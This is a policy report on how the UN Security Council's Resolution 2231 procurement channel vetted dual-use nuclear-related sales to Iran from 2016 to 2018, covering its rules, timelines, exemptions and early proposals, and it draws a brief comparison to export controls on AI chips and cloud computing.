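# The procurement channel for Iran's nuclear-related imports under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, and its lessons for vetting purchases of AI chips and cloud computing

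## How Iran bought nuclear goods before 2015, and why the deal created an approved route

The United Nations Security Council used the procurement channel to approve or refuse, case by case, sales to Iran of goods that could serve a nuclear programme. The channel was part of the nuclear deal (formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA) that Iran concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as coordinator. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The same month, the Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which made the channel binding on every UN member. The channel opened in January 2016, handled 52 proposals, almost all of them before 2021, and closed when the earlier UN sanctions returned.

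Governments that restrict exports of AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models, now face a similar difficulty. Most buyers are ordinary businesses, but a few are not, and a customer who cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them from a cloud company abroad. In the Iranian channel, states tried to separate the two kinds of buyer by reviewing one sale at a time, and they left a record of the attempt.

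### Dual-use goods and the two lists

A dual-use good has ordinary industrial uses and could also serve a weapons programme. Carbon fibre, for example, is light, stiff and strong, and the aerospace industry uses the best grades. Iranian orders for lower grades listed end uses such as wind-turbine blades, car parts, power cables and concrete repair, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014). The panel, a small team of independent investigators who reported to the Security Council on sanctions breaches, doubted the concrete claim because glass fibre does that job for less money. Some of Iran's gas centrifuges also have carbon-fibre rotors. These machines spin uranium gas at great speed to enrich it, which means raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need.

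Car factories need precise machine tools, which cut or grind metal to shape, and so do workshops that make parts for centrifuges or missiles. Capacitors store electrical energy and then release it. Some can help detonate a nuclear weapon, but capacitors are also used in commercial mining, as Lincy and Mostatabi (2018) pointed out in *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*. A customs officer could identify either item correctly and still not know what it would be used for.

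The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an association of exporting states, keeps two lists of goods that its members agree to control, and those lists defined most of what the channel covered. The group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* explains that Part 1 covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and Part 2 covers dual-use items. Part 1 is called the "trigger list" because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the group's *Guidelines Part 2*, an item belongs on the dual-use list if it could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. That list includes machine tools under industrial equipment, carbon fibre under materials,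 and certain capacitors under "components for nuclear explosive devices".

Members drew up the dual-use list, the newer of the two, in 1991 and 1992, after a state that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty was found to have a secret weapons programme. According to the group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, much of that programme's effort had gone into buying uncontrolled industrial goods and using them to build items on the trigger list.

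Hardly any entry on the dual-use list covers a whole class of goods. Carbon fibre, for example, is listed only if it passes one of two tests. Its stiffness divided by its weight per unit of volume must be at least 12.7 million metres, or its breaking strength divided by the same weight must be at least 235,000 metres. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015), the panel calculated values of about 15.8 million and 324,000 metres for a fibre that a smuggler had sent to Iran, well above both thresholds. Machine tools are judged mainly on precision. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a lathe or milling machine is generally listed if it can position a cut to better than six thousandths of a millimetre, though machines that can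 make only gears or crankshafts are exempt.

Each member government, rather than the NSG itself, approves or refuses a sale by granting or withholding an export licence under its own law. When one member refuses, it tells the others so that they can refuse too if the buyer comes to them, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the "no undercut" policy. Under the group's guidelines, licensing officers should consider whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the end user, meaning the person or firm that will work with them. Officers should also obtain a statement from the end user of what the goods are for and where they will be.

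A written statement cannot physically stop a buyer from moving a machine. In 2006, one Japanese machine-tool manufacturer began fitting its machines with sensors that detect a move from the declared site. Once moved, a machine will not restart without a one-time password. Japan's economy ministry recommended the system to all the country's manufacturers in 2010.

NSG members should also require a licence for goods on neither list if the goods may be intended for a nuclear explosive. Governments call this a catch-all rule. Of the 30 cases of dual-use goods that the UN Panel of Experts examined for its 2014 report, only three involved items on the control lists. Authorities stopped the other 27 under catch-all rules, because intelligence suggested a banned use or a banned user. These cases do not show how much got through, because they include only what intelligence services caught and governments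 chose to report.

### Buying abroad, and buying under a ban

Lincy and Mostatabi, who write for Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, say that in the late 1980s Iran began a secret nuclear weapons programme and started using illicit supply networks. Iran has insisted that such allegations are unfounded. The IAEA judged its own information about past work on a nuclear explosive to be credible overall.

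After decades of practice, Iran still needed foreign suppliers for some goods. By 2014 it could make a carbon-fibre rotor at home, but it imported the fibre. The panel noticed that it was inspecting more shipments of raw materials than in earlier years, which is consistent with Iran having learned to make parts from imported materials.

The Security Council began to restrict this trade in December 2006 with Resolution 1737, and tightened the rules in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Together, the four resolutions banned the supply of goods for enrichment, other sensitive nuclear work and ballistic missiles, and froze the assets of named people and firms. The last, Resolution 1929 of June 2010, also called for inspections of suspect cargo and the seizure of any banned goods found. It created an eight-member Panel of Experts to collect information from governments, examine reported breaches and recommend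 improvements.

The UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011) found that sanctions were slowing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, but that Iran's evasion of them was "wilful and continuing". It also described governments struggling to stop specific purchases while letting legitimate trade continue. Iran was then the world's third-largest exporter of crude oil and did nearly $130 billion of trade in goods in 2009. A country with an economy of that size buys many valves and pumps for ordinary industrial uses.

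The panel's reports repeatedly describe two methods of evasion. A front company buys in its own name for a hidden customer. Transshipment sends goods through a third country so that the export papers do not show their final destination. In a German case from 2012 and 2013, a businessman used both. He obtained vacuum pumps, valves and similar goods and sent them to another of his companies, in the United Arab Emirates. They were then sent to a front company in Iran that bought for a missile manufacturer under UN sanctions. None of the goods were on a control list, but the sale was illegal because of the end user. German investigators eventually counted eight front companies for that manufacturer.

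A seller may not know that its goods are bound for Iran. In 2011, a Finnish firm agreed to sell a frequency converter, which controls the speed of electric motors, to an engineering company in Pakistan. The firm needed no licence under Finnish law. The freight companies handling the shipment then tried to redirect it to Tehran and hid this from the manufacturer. An airline refused the cargo. A second attempt went through Dubai, where customs officers impounded the goods because the documents were inconsistent.

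Carbon fibre reached Iran in a similar way. In 2008 an American who ran a company in Tehran arranged a shipment there from the United States through Luxembourg and Dubai, claiming that it was for natural gas tanks. That shipment arrived, but British authorities intercepted a second one, of more than three tonnes, in 2009, and an American court convicted the man in 2013. The cover story was plausible because manufacturers do make such tanks from carbon fibre.

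Investigators usually could not identify the end user. In eight of the 30 cases in the 2014 report, the panel received no shipping documents. Where it did receive them, the named recipient was a trading company, freight forwarder or private individual in 16 cases and a petrochemical firm in two. The panel could establish whether the goods were connected to a banned programme in only a handful of cases.

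### Fewer reports, 2013 to 2015

Several governments told the panel that attempted purchases had fallen since the middle of 2013, around when Hassan Rouhani was elected president and serious negotiations restarted. Member states reported no new cases to the panel during its final year of work, and its 2015 report described none.

The UN Panel of Experts offered two explanations and did not choose between them. Iran might have been buying less, or some governments might have kept quiet to avoid upsetting the talks. The evidence for the second explanation is limited but hard to dismiss. Some states told the panel privately that Iran's purchasing was "basically unchanged" and that Iran was still seeking goods just below the control thresholds, but they provided no evidence. In April 2015 the British government told the panel it knew of an active Iranian nuclear procurement network with links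 to two centrifuge companies. Another government described an Iranian attempt that January to buy compressors by naming a false end user, but the supplier's parent company replied that neither the supplier nor its agents could find any trace of the request. All this information reached the panel too late for it to investigate.

Governments also took anywhere from a few months to several years to report a seizure, so even if they had reported every one, the reports would have lagged well behind events. Probably nobody outside a few intelligence services knew whether Iran's buying had dropped. The number of reported breaches depends on how much smuggling there is, how much of it governments detect and how much they choose to disclose, and between 2013 and 2015 they had an obvious diplomatic reason to disclose less.

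### The negotiators' problem

Leaving the ban in place would have conflicted with the deal, which allowed Iran to keep a nuclear programme that needed parts, with limits on enrichment. The panel had foreseen this conflict in June 2014, when it noted that Iran might soon have an internationally accepted right to do certain nuclear work while the Council still forbade anyone to supply it. Some governments were already unsure which rules applied. Civilian industry was also waiting to trade, and by 2015 foreign companies were sending delegations to Tehran and signing preliminary understandings.

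If they had instead lifted the ban and put nothing in its place, Iran could have bought carbon fibre for a hidden enrichment plant as easily as for wind turbines. Inspections were only a partial safeguard. In early 2015 the IAEA had daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and it could confirm that the material Iran had declared was where it should be, but not that Iran had declared everything. In *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, Albright and Stricker (2016) warned that Iran might equip a covert centrifuge plant or stockpile parts for a rapid expansion if the deal collapsed. They argued that inspectors would have trouble detecting either, even with the wider access that the deal gave them. Both, however, would probably require purchases abroad.

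So the parties created an approved route. A government that wanted to permit a sale of listed goods first needed the Security Council's approval, which followed a review by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group. The group consisted of the deal's parties, including Iran. The goods could be for the nuclear programme that the deal allowed or for civilian industry. The group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) applies the same requirement to related services, such as training and finance, and to Iranian investment in certain nuclear businesses abroad.

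The channel had two purposes. It allowed legitimate trade, and it required prior approval, so any sale of listed goods that bypassed it was a breach, whatever the buyer meant to do with them. The old ban had also prohibited sales of listed goods, but it treated all buyers alike. A carmaker in Tehran that wanted a precise milling machine had much the same reason to hide its name as a centrifuge workshop did. In 2014 the panel had complained that the methods Iran used to conceal banned purchases could also serve its lawful trade. Once the carmaker had a lawful way to buy, secrecy became much harder to explain. The European Union later described the channel as "the only alternative to attempts for irregular transfers".

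This reasoning assumes that honest buyers would use the channel. If they found it too slow or had never heard of it, a purchase outside it would still be a breach, but it would be weak evidence of the buyer's intentions.

From the start, some nuclear-related purchases did not need approval through the channel. Equipment for light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor, needed only a notification to the Council, as did agreed work at two of Iran's nuclear sites. Goods on neither list had made up nearly all of the panel's cases in 2014, but the channel covered them only if the exporting state judged that they could contribute to something the deal forbade. Albright and Stricker thought the channel also had an unstated purpose, which was to keep dual-use goods away from Iran's missile and arms industries. Iran resisted that reading.

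## The rules of the channel, step by step

The channel's rules were spread across four documents. Annex B of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) listed the dealings with Iran that needed approval. Annex IV of the nuclear deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service as the EEAS's *JCPOA Annex IV*, described the review. A three-page note, the UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), explained the Council's own part. The working details and forms came from the *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), which the JCPOA Joint Commission, the committee through which the parties oversaw the deal, took on 14 January 2016, two days before the channel opened. The four texts differ in places, and some of the differences affected which sales the channel could stop.

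### What needed approval

Resolution 2231 required "all States without exception", including those that had never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to get the Security Council's approval for each sale of listed goods to Iran. A government had to control goods leaving its own ports, sales by its nationals abroad, and shipments on vessels and aircraft under its flag, whatever country the goods came from. If a German trader in Dubai had offered Iran a listed Japanese lathe, both Germany and the United Arab Emirates would have had to prevent the sale until the Council approved it.

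The resolution referred to specific editions of the lists. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group revised them, the channel continued to use the old editions until the Council adopted the new ones, as it did on 1 August 2017, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items Referred to in Paragraph 2* (2017).

Goods on neither list needed approval if the exporting government judged that they could help Iran with forbidden work on enrichment, heavy water or reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. (Heavy water allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium, and such a reactor can be a good source of plutonium.) Annex IV is broader and covers any activity inconsistent with the deal, which would include developing the explosive parts of a bomb. The application form followed the resolution's narrower wording. Under either version, the exporting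 government alone made the judgment, and it didn't have to apply for approval if it saw no danger. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vacuum pump without either breaking the rules.

The requirement also covered related services, including loans and brokering. A company therefore needed approval to teach Iranian engineers to use a listed machine already in Iran, just as it would to sell them a new one. A foreign government also needed approval to let Iran buy a stake in a uranium mine on its territory, or in a business that produced or used nuclear materials and technology on the trigger list.

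The rules did not clearly assign the review of sales to military buyers. Resolution 2231 required approval for every sale of listed dual-use goods, whoever the buyer was, but Annex IV gave the Procurement Working Group the job of reviewing such sales only if the goods were for Iran's permitted nuclear programme or for a civilian use outside it. Albright and Stricker reported that during a trial run of the procedures in December 2015, Iran argued, with Russian support, that anything military was outside the group's remit. On that view, the group could not stop a sale to a missile factory and could only pass it to the Council. The Joint Commission's decision allowed for this reading, because members could return a proposal to the Council without a recommendation if they agreed that it was outside their remit.

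The argument probably mattered less for orders that stated a military use than for those that hid one. Few exporters would have named a missile factory on the form, and Albright and Stricker expected the Council to refuse such a sale anyway. They worried more that Iran would give a false civilian use. Goods only on a separate UN list of missile technology went straight to the Council, without passing through the Joint Commission, but goods on both that list and a nuclear one had to go through the channel.

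### Who had to apply

Only governments and international organisations could submit a proposal. A machine-tool company, for example, applied to its own government for an export licence as usual, and the government had to notice that the sale fell under Resolution 2231 and send a proposal to the Security Council. If the sale involved several countries, the first state that needed approval submitted the proposal and named the other firms taking part. The Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group warned in its guide that companies that wrote to the Council directly would get no answer.

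Reviewers therefore saw a sale only if the exporter had approached its government and an official had recognised the goods. Recognising them could require a technical calculation, as the carbon-fibre thresholds show. Albright and Stricker called this a "fundamental challenge", because a surprising number of countries had no effective export controls. A government that was unsure could ask the Working Group, which tried to reply within nine working days. The group could advise whether a sale was covered and whether an application was complete, but would not predict the outcome.

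Iran had no matching duty to report its orders. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, a 2018 analysis by Katherine Bauer and Elana DeLozier, Iran had insisted during the negotiations that the exporting state carry the responsibility. Bauer and DeLozier thought this let Iran off too lightly, since it could have refused goods that arrived without approval. Annex IV partly supports their view. Iran did not have to show that it had checked for approval, but it had promised, like all parties to the deal, to take part in covered sales only after the Council had approved them.

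Albright and Stricker wanted Iran to report every request to a foreign supplier for controlled goods. Reviewers could then have compared those requests with the proposals they received and found any request that had no matching proposal. A buyer acting in secret would not have reported its requests, so the change would have been more useful for finding honest sales that an exporting government had overlooked.

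### The application and the Iranian signature

An application had to describe the goods, give contact details for the exporter and the importer, and state what the goods were for and where the buyer would use them. It also had to include an end-use certificate, a signed Iranian statement confirming that use and location. Governments could send the export licence number, the contract date and the transport details later, but the Council had to have them before the goods left. The Joint Commission provided an optional application form.

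The instructions show which mistakes the reviewers expected. A description should not be as vague as "tools" or give only a product name. If a company ordered a machine through its head office for a factory in another city, the application had to give the factory's address. Applicants were supposed to list agents, brokers and freight forwarders on a separate sheet and explain what each one did. An incomplete application would probably fail.

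The form had no space for earlier refusals. Albright and Stricker wanted applicants to state whether another government had already turned the buyer down. They reported that Russia had instead proposed deleting the existing record of refusals to Iranian buyers. That had some logic, since governments had refused many of those sales under a ban that no longer existed, but it would also have destroyed evidence about which buyers had lied.

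The end user signed the certificate first, and then an Iranian authority signed to confirm it. For nuclear purchases this was the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's nuclear programme, and for civilian purchases it was the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade. Both promised that the goods would not be used for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. The model certificate therefore committed Iran not to use the goods for such missiles, even though Iran disputed the group's authority over military sales. Iran also promised not to pass the goods to anyone else in the country without the exporting state's consent.

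The ministry's signature was poor evidence of honest intentions if the state itself was behind a false purchase, but it put Iran's government on record. If a machine later turned up in a centrifuge workshop, this would contradict a written statement by the government as well as one by a trading company that might no longer exist.

Governments needed the same paperwork for goods going to Iran only temporarily. A machine displayed at a Tehran trade fair had to go through the whole procedure, including the certificate, though the members promised to try to handle it faster. The Working Group explained this in 2016 after one state asked about such cases, and the Joint Commission reported the exchange (United Nations, 2016).

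### Seven votes and a time limit

Each state in the deal, including Iran, had one vote in the Working Group. There were seven such states until the United States left in 2018. The EU's foreign policy chief, or a deputy, served as Coordinator, circulating documents and tracking deadlines, but had no vote on sales. The group normally met in Vienna every three weeks. If the goods were for Iran's nuclear programme, the Coordinator also sent the proposal to the IAEA, which could attend as an observer. The IAEA did not receive proposals for non-nuclear civilian uses.

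Iran voted on its own purchases, but it could not push a sale through, because any other member could block it. As a member, Iran also learned which governments objected to which buyers, because the Coordinator told every member how the others had voted. A government that suspected a buyer because of secret intelligence had to decide how much to explain in front of Iran.

The Coordinator had one working day to forward a proposal to the members, and the time limits ran from when it was forwarded. If the proposal was not in a language the reviewers could use, UN staff translated it first, and the translation time did not count.

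| Step | Working days allowed | Longest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Working Group reply | 20 | 20 |
| Extension, if a member asks for one | 10 | 30 |
| Two members may refer a refusal to the Joint Commission | 5 | 35 |
| The Joint Commission decides | 10 | 45 |
| The Security Council may overturn the recommendation | 5 | 50 |

If all the members approved, the Coordinator could recommend the sale at once. Under Annex IV, silence counted as approval at the end of day 30. A single refusal blocked the sale unless at least two members asked the Joint Commission, within five working days, to reconsider it. The Commission then had ten working days to decide by consensus. Since the same governments sat on both bodies, the others could use that time to try to persuade the one that had refused, but it could still block the sale.

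The longest route to a recommendation took 45 working days, or nine weeks if no public holidays fell in between. Few disputes could have lasted that long, because under the Joint Commission's decision a refusal in the first 20 days ruled out an extension. A sale reached day 45 only if someone asked for more time, nobody refused by day 20, and someone refused before day 30. An early refusal followed by a referral took at most 35 working days. The resolution mentions only the limits of 20 and 30 days and allows no separate time for disputes.

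In July 2017 the Facilitator, the Council member overseeing the resolution that year, put the time from submission to decision at 46 calendar days (UN Security Council briefing, *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)*, 2017). A sale that every member approved on the 20th working day would have taken about 38 calendar days, including a day at each end for paperwork and five working days for the Council. With a full extension, it would have taken about 52. The reported 46 days falls between these, so reviewers were probably using part of the extension, at least in some cases.

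Albright and Stricker thought seven weeks was too short for the review and wanted several more. Officials told them that each government agency typically had between one and five days to examine a proposal, and tracing the owners of an unfamiliar Iranian company can easily take longer. They also wanted the United States to refuse proposals by default until the channel was better established, making exceptions only when it had confirmed that the buyers had no military links and that someone would check the goods in Iran.

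That policy would have been hard to reconcile with the resolution, which called for the Joint Commission to review proposals "with a view to recommending approval" where they were consistent with the deal. The resolution also called for a "detailed and thorough review", and the deadlines made it hard to do both. The rules encouraged a member with doubts to refuse, because the sale would go ahead if it said nothing. Refusing had few consequences for that government, since the exporting state could apply again. The buyer, who might have done nothing wrong, had to wait through another review.

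### The Security Council's five days

The Working Group's decision went to the UN Security Council as a recommendation of the Joint Commission. Under the Council's note, a recommendation to approve or refuse a request took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within that time. Any Council member could call for a vote, but was expected to explain why the recommendation was wrong.

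A permanent member can normally veto a measure it opposes, but under this procedure a government that opposed a sale needed the Council to pass a resolution to block it, and any permanent member that favoured the sale could veto that resolution. This hardly mattered while all five permanent members sat in the Working Group, because each could already refuse a sale there. It mattered more to the United States after 2018. The Washington Institute noted that the United States, having lost its seat in the group, would have to rely on the remaining members to refuse a dangerous sale.

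Security Council members outside the Joint Commission had little power over the result. They received a copy of each proposal at the start and could send information or opinions, which the resolution encouraged the Commission to consider.

When the Council approved a sale, it sent the exporting state a letter with a reference number, which the companies could show to customs officers. The approval could also cover payment, transport and insurance for that sale if the state gave the Council the details beforehand. If the buyer wanted an additional item, the state had to submit a new proposal.

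### Who could check the goods in Iran

Who could check goods after delivery depended on which list the goods were on. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where Iran intended to use items on the trigger list, and it had to let the exporting state verify the use of items on the dual-use list. The Joint Commission could provide experts to help if the exporting state asked for them or if the Commission thought them necessary when it approved the sale.

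Annex IV gave nobody a right to inspect catch-all goods. The resolution partly filled this gap by requiring the exporting state to obtain a right to verify the use and location of "any supplied item" that the Council had approved, so a government selling an unlisted pump had to secure that right itself. The exporting state and Iran had to agree on the practical arrangements, including for listed goods. The application form required only a ticked box confirming that the right existed, and details were optional.

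The rules required an exporting state to be able to inspect the goods it supplied, but did not require it to carry out any checks. It also had to notify the Council within ten days of supplying the goods, as well as the IAEA if they were listed. A government that had just helped one of its companies win a contract had little reason to look for evidence that the buyer had lied. Albright and Stricker, who knew of no checks when they wrote, proposed letting any member of the Working Group inspect dual-use goods. Governments with no interest in the sale could then have done the checking, though Iran would have had to accept inspectors from governments it trusted less than its suppliers.

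### One sale, approved and refused

Suppose an Italian company wants to sell a coordinate measuring machine to a car factory in Iran. The machine touches a metal part with a probe at many points and compares its dimensions with the design. A carmaker uses it to check engine parts, and a centrifuge workshop could use it to check rotors. This sale is invented, but real proposals included a machine of the same type and several buyers in the car industry.

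The company applies to the Italian authorities for an export licence. An official checks the machine's accuracy against the dual-use list, finds that the machine is covered and asks for an end-use certificate. The factory and Iran's industry ministry both sign the certificate. Italy emails the proposal to the UN in English, so it needs no translation. UN staff pass it to the Coordinator and the members of the Council, and the next working day the Coordinator sends it to the seven members of the Working Group. The IAEA does not receive the proposal, because the use is civilian.

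By day 20, five members have approved. A sixth asks for more time to find out whether the factory also makes parts for military trucks, and the seventh has not replied. The deadline moves to day 30. Italy sends a description of the production line, which satisfies the sixth member, and the seventh member's silence then counts as approval. The Coordinator sends a positive recommendation to the Council one working day later. The Council adopts no resolution against it in the next five working days, and Italy receives its letter. The process has taken 37 working days, a little over seven weeks. Italy supplies the missing transport details, the machine leaves, and Italy notifies the Council and the IAEA within ten days. Italian officials may then visit the factory to confirm that the machine is there.

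The same proposal could also fail. Suppose that on day 29 the sixth member finds that the address on the certificate belongs to a trading company's warehouse, and refuses. Two other members think there may be an innocent explanation, such as the carmaker renting the building, and on day 35 they refer the case to the Joint Commission. The Commission discusses it until day 45, but the sixth member still objects. Without a consensus, the Coordinator sends the Council a negative recommendation along with the members' questions. The refusal becomes final after five more working days. Counting the day for forwarding, Italy has waited 51 working days, or just over ten weeks.

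Italy can correct the address and apply again under the original reference number, but the time limits start over. By then, the carmaker may have bought a less accurate machine that is not on the list. If the warehouse was a front, its owner now knows which detail exposed it.

### The exemptions

Some of the most sensitive nuclear work in Iran did not need approval. The resolution exempted most supplies for light-water reactors: reactor equipment on the trigger list, low-enriched uranium in finished fuel assemblies, and dual-use goods for use only in such reactors. In practice this meant the Russian-supplied power station at Bushehr. The resolution also exempted goods and services for three projects connected with the deal. Iran was to adapt some of the centrifuges at the Fordow enrichment plant to produce stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements. It was also to rebuild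 its unfinished reactor at Arak to a design that would produce much less plutonium suitable for weapons, and to send enriched uranium above its 300-kilogram limit abroad in exchange for natural uranium.

The supplying state still had to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and obtain a right to check the goods. It also had to notify the Council, with a deadline that depended on the activity, as the Facilitator explained in the UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016). For Fordow, Arak and the uranium exchange, the state had to notify both the Council and the Joint Commission ten days in advance. For light-water reactors, it had to notify the Council within ten days of the transaction, so the Council could learn of a shipment after it had arrived.

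Albright and Stricker (2016), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, called the exemptions for Fordow and Arak "troubling". They later wrote that Russia had pressed for these exemptions with China's help, and that the United States and the Europeans had given in. Russia was to do the work at Fordow and China had a leading part at Arak, so the governments that wanted less scrutiny were the suppliers. Albright and Stricker feared that Iranian specialists visiting Russia could learn things about centrifuges that would also be useful for enriching uranium. They doubted that Russia and China would report everything, given the two countries' record of obstructing UN investigations. They objected less to the exemption for Bushehr.

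The Washington Institute defended the three exempt projects as gains for non-proliferation, since they would leave Iran less able to make material for a bomb. In November 2018, six months after leaving the deal, the Trump administration still allowed work at Arak, Bushehr and Fordow to continue for a time, saying that this would reduce the risks at Arak and help to keep Fordow from returning to sensitive uses. The statement appears in Iran Watch's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Program* (2018).

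The administration also argued in 2018 that the projects gave outsiders a better view of Iran's programme, but it later abandoned that argument. When it withdrew its permission for the Arak work in May 2020, the senior State Department official Christopher Ford said that the projects then ending had provided little visibility, and called the one at Arak "a glorified series of committee meetings" (briefing reproduced in the Iran Primer's *U.S. Ends Sanctions Waivers for Iran Nuclear Projects*, 2020). Ford was defending the decision to end the work, so he had a reason to play down its value. But he also said that Iran had removed the old reactor's core and filled it with concrete, so the project had already achieved something that did not depend on visibility.

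Even if a project is useful, the goods that go into it may still need review. At Arak, the parties had another form of control, because the Joint Commission had to approve the reactor's final design before construction began. At Fordow, Annex IV entitled the Commission only to advance information about the projects. The critics' objection is therefore strongest at Fordow, where the equipment and expertise concerned centrifuges. Full review would also have had a drawback, since any of the seven governments could have held up a conversion they had all agreed was desirable.

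### A planned life of ten years

The approval requirement was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal formally took effect. The channel opened only in January 2016, so it would have operated for nine years and nine months. The requirement could end sooner if the earlier UN sanctions returned. If the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, states would no longer need approval and would only have to notify the Council and the Joint Commission of each sale at least ten working days ahead.

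The UN restrictions on missile-related sales were due to end after eight years, two years before the channel. For those last two years, the channel would have been the only UN control on a precision machine tool that could be used in either a missile factory or a centrifuge workshop. Albright and Stricker wanted the channel to continue indefinitely, or until the Council chose to end it. Under the agreed timetable, a buyer who could wait until October 2025 would have needed only an export licence from the seller's own government.

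## The first proposals, January 2016 to May 2018

The channel opened on 16 January 2016. *Letter dated 25 July 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016) records only one proposal in the first six months, which a government submitted on 26 April and withdrew on 1 June. Román Oyarzun Marchesi, Spain's ambassador to the UN, was the Facilitator that year. The next two proposals arrived on 6 October, and the Council approved both on 17 November, ten months after the channel opened, according to the January 2017 *Security Council* report by Sebastiano Cardi, the Italian ambassador who had just taken over as Facilitator.

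Part of the delay was administrative. Behzad Saberi, who represented Iran in the Procurement Working Group, told a panel in Vienna in June 2017 that serious preparation for the channel began only after January 2016 because other work had been more pressing until then. Iran also needed time to set up a procedure for issuing end-use certificates. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which co-hosted the panel, reported Saberi's remarks in *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017).

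Proposals then became more frequent. The Joint Commission and the Facilitator each reported to the Council about twice a year, and their combined figures cover all 37 proposals received by mid-June 2018. Each row below shows the final outcomes of the proposals received in one period, even if they were decided later.

| Period | Received | Running total | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
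| January to mid-July 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-July to December 2016 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| January to mid-June 2017 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Mid-June to mid-December 2017 | 8 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mid-December 2017 to mid-June 2018 | 13 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | | 24 | 4 | 9 |

The Council refused no proposals in the first 17 months. By late June 2017, it had approved ten of the first 16, two had been withdrawn, and four were still under review (UN Security Council, *7990th meeting*, 2017). Cardi (2017) reported the first three refusals in *Letter dated 15 December 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator*.

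*Letter dated 21 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*, by Cardi's Dutch successor, Karel van Oosterom (2018), listed 24 approvals, three refusals, seven withdrawals and three proposals under review as of mid-June. The Secretary-General's report to the Security Council that month has the same figures. Lincy and Mostatabi summarised these documents in July 2018 but gave only two refusals, so their breakdown adds up to 36 proposals instead of 37. Three refusals is correct and matches the half-yearly figures. The Joint Commission later told the Security Council that the last three proposals had ended in one refusal and two withdrawals.

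Officials made the growth sound steadier than it was. In December 2017 Cardi wrote of "steady confidence" in the channel, after a half-year in which proposals had fallen from ten to eight and no new country had applied. Four states had used the channel by June 2017 and five by June 2018, including some outside the nuclear deal. Exempt trade was also growing. In the last half-year of this period, according to van Oosterom, states sent the Council 12 notifications of nuclear-related transfers and work that needed no approval, one fewer than the number of proposals: eight for light-water reactors, two for Fordow and two for Arak.

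### Goods and buyers

The fullest public description of the first 16 proposals comes from Albright and Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. About two thirds of the proposals came from Germany, and some of those seem to have been for equipment that Germany had refused to let Iran buy under the old sanctions. The goods included machine tools, a coordinate measuring machine, capacitors, carbon fibre, a plunger pump and frequency changers. Smugglers had sought several of the same types of goods for Iran before 2015.

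Six of the 16 proposals named users in the car industry, and two in oil and gas. There was one each for aluminium cans, medicines, dentistry, cement and the nuclear industry. The other three were for goods that exporters wanted to show or demonstrate in Iran.

Albright and Stricker pointed out that Iran had used the car, oil and gas, and dental industries as fronts for illegal purchases, and therefore wanted rigorous checks. Those industries account for nine of the 16 proposals, but this is weak evidence that the buyers were fronts, because real companies in those industries need such goods too. A front company claims to make car parts because real makers of car parts buy machine tools. Reviewers could learn very little from the industry on the form, and had to find out whether the named company did the work it claimed.

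The one nuclear proposal came from Russia, which wanted to trade yellowcake, a concentrated natural uranium powder, for Iranian heavy water. The exemption for uranium exchanges did not cover heavy water, so Russia had to apply. This was almost certainly the proposal of 15 November 2016, the only one Cardi listed for that half-year that involved an item on the trigger list. The Council approved it 43 days later, on 28 December.

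### The Kazakh uranium

Iran also wanted to buy yellowcake from Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state nuclear company, signed a supply contract with Iran in April 2016. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, described the plan in February 2017, according to *Iran plans to buy Kazakh uranium ore*, a wire story in Lincoln Daily News. Kazakhstan would send about 650 tonnes over two years and 300 tonnes in the third year. Iran would enrich the last 300 tonnes and return them.

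Salehi said that five members of the committee overseeing the deal had agreed in writing but Britain had changed its mind at the last moment. In Azernews' *Iran to buy 950 tons of yellow cake from Kazakhstan*, he blamed the reversal on the American presidential election and developments in the Middle East. In April, Sepahvand (2017) reported in *Tehran slams UK for preventing yellow cake purchase* that a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry had called Britain's "negative vote" contrary to its commitments. In May, another Iranian official told IRNA (2017), the state news agency, that all six powers, including Britain, had at first accepted the purchase.

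Albright and Stricker heard a different account from what they called knowledgeable sources, who said the six powers together advised Kazakhstan not to submit a proposal because it would not succeed. The two accounts could both be true. A single refusal could block a sale, so if Britain had made its opposition known, the others had good reason to warn Kazakhstan off.

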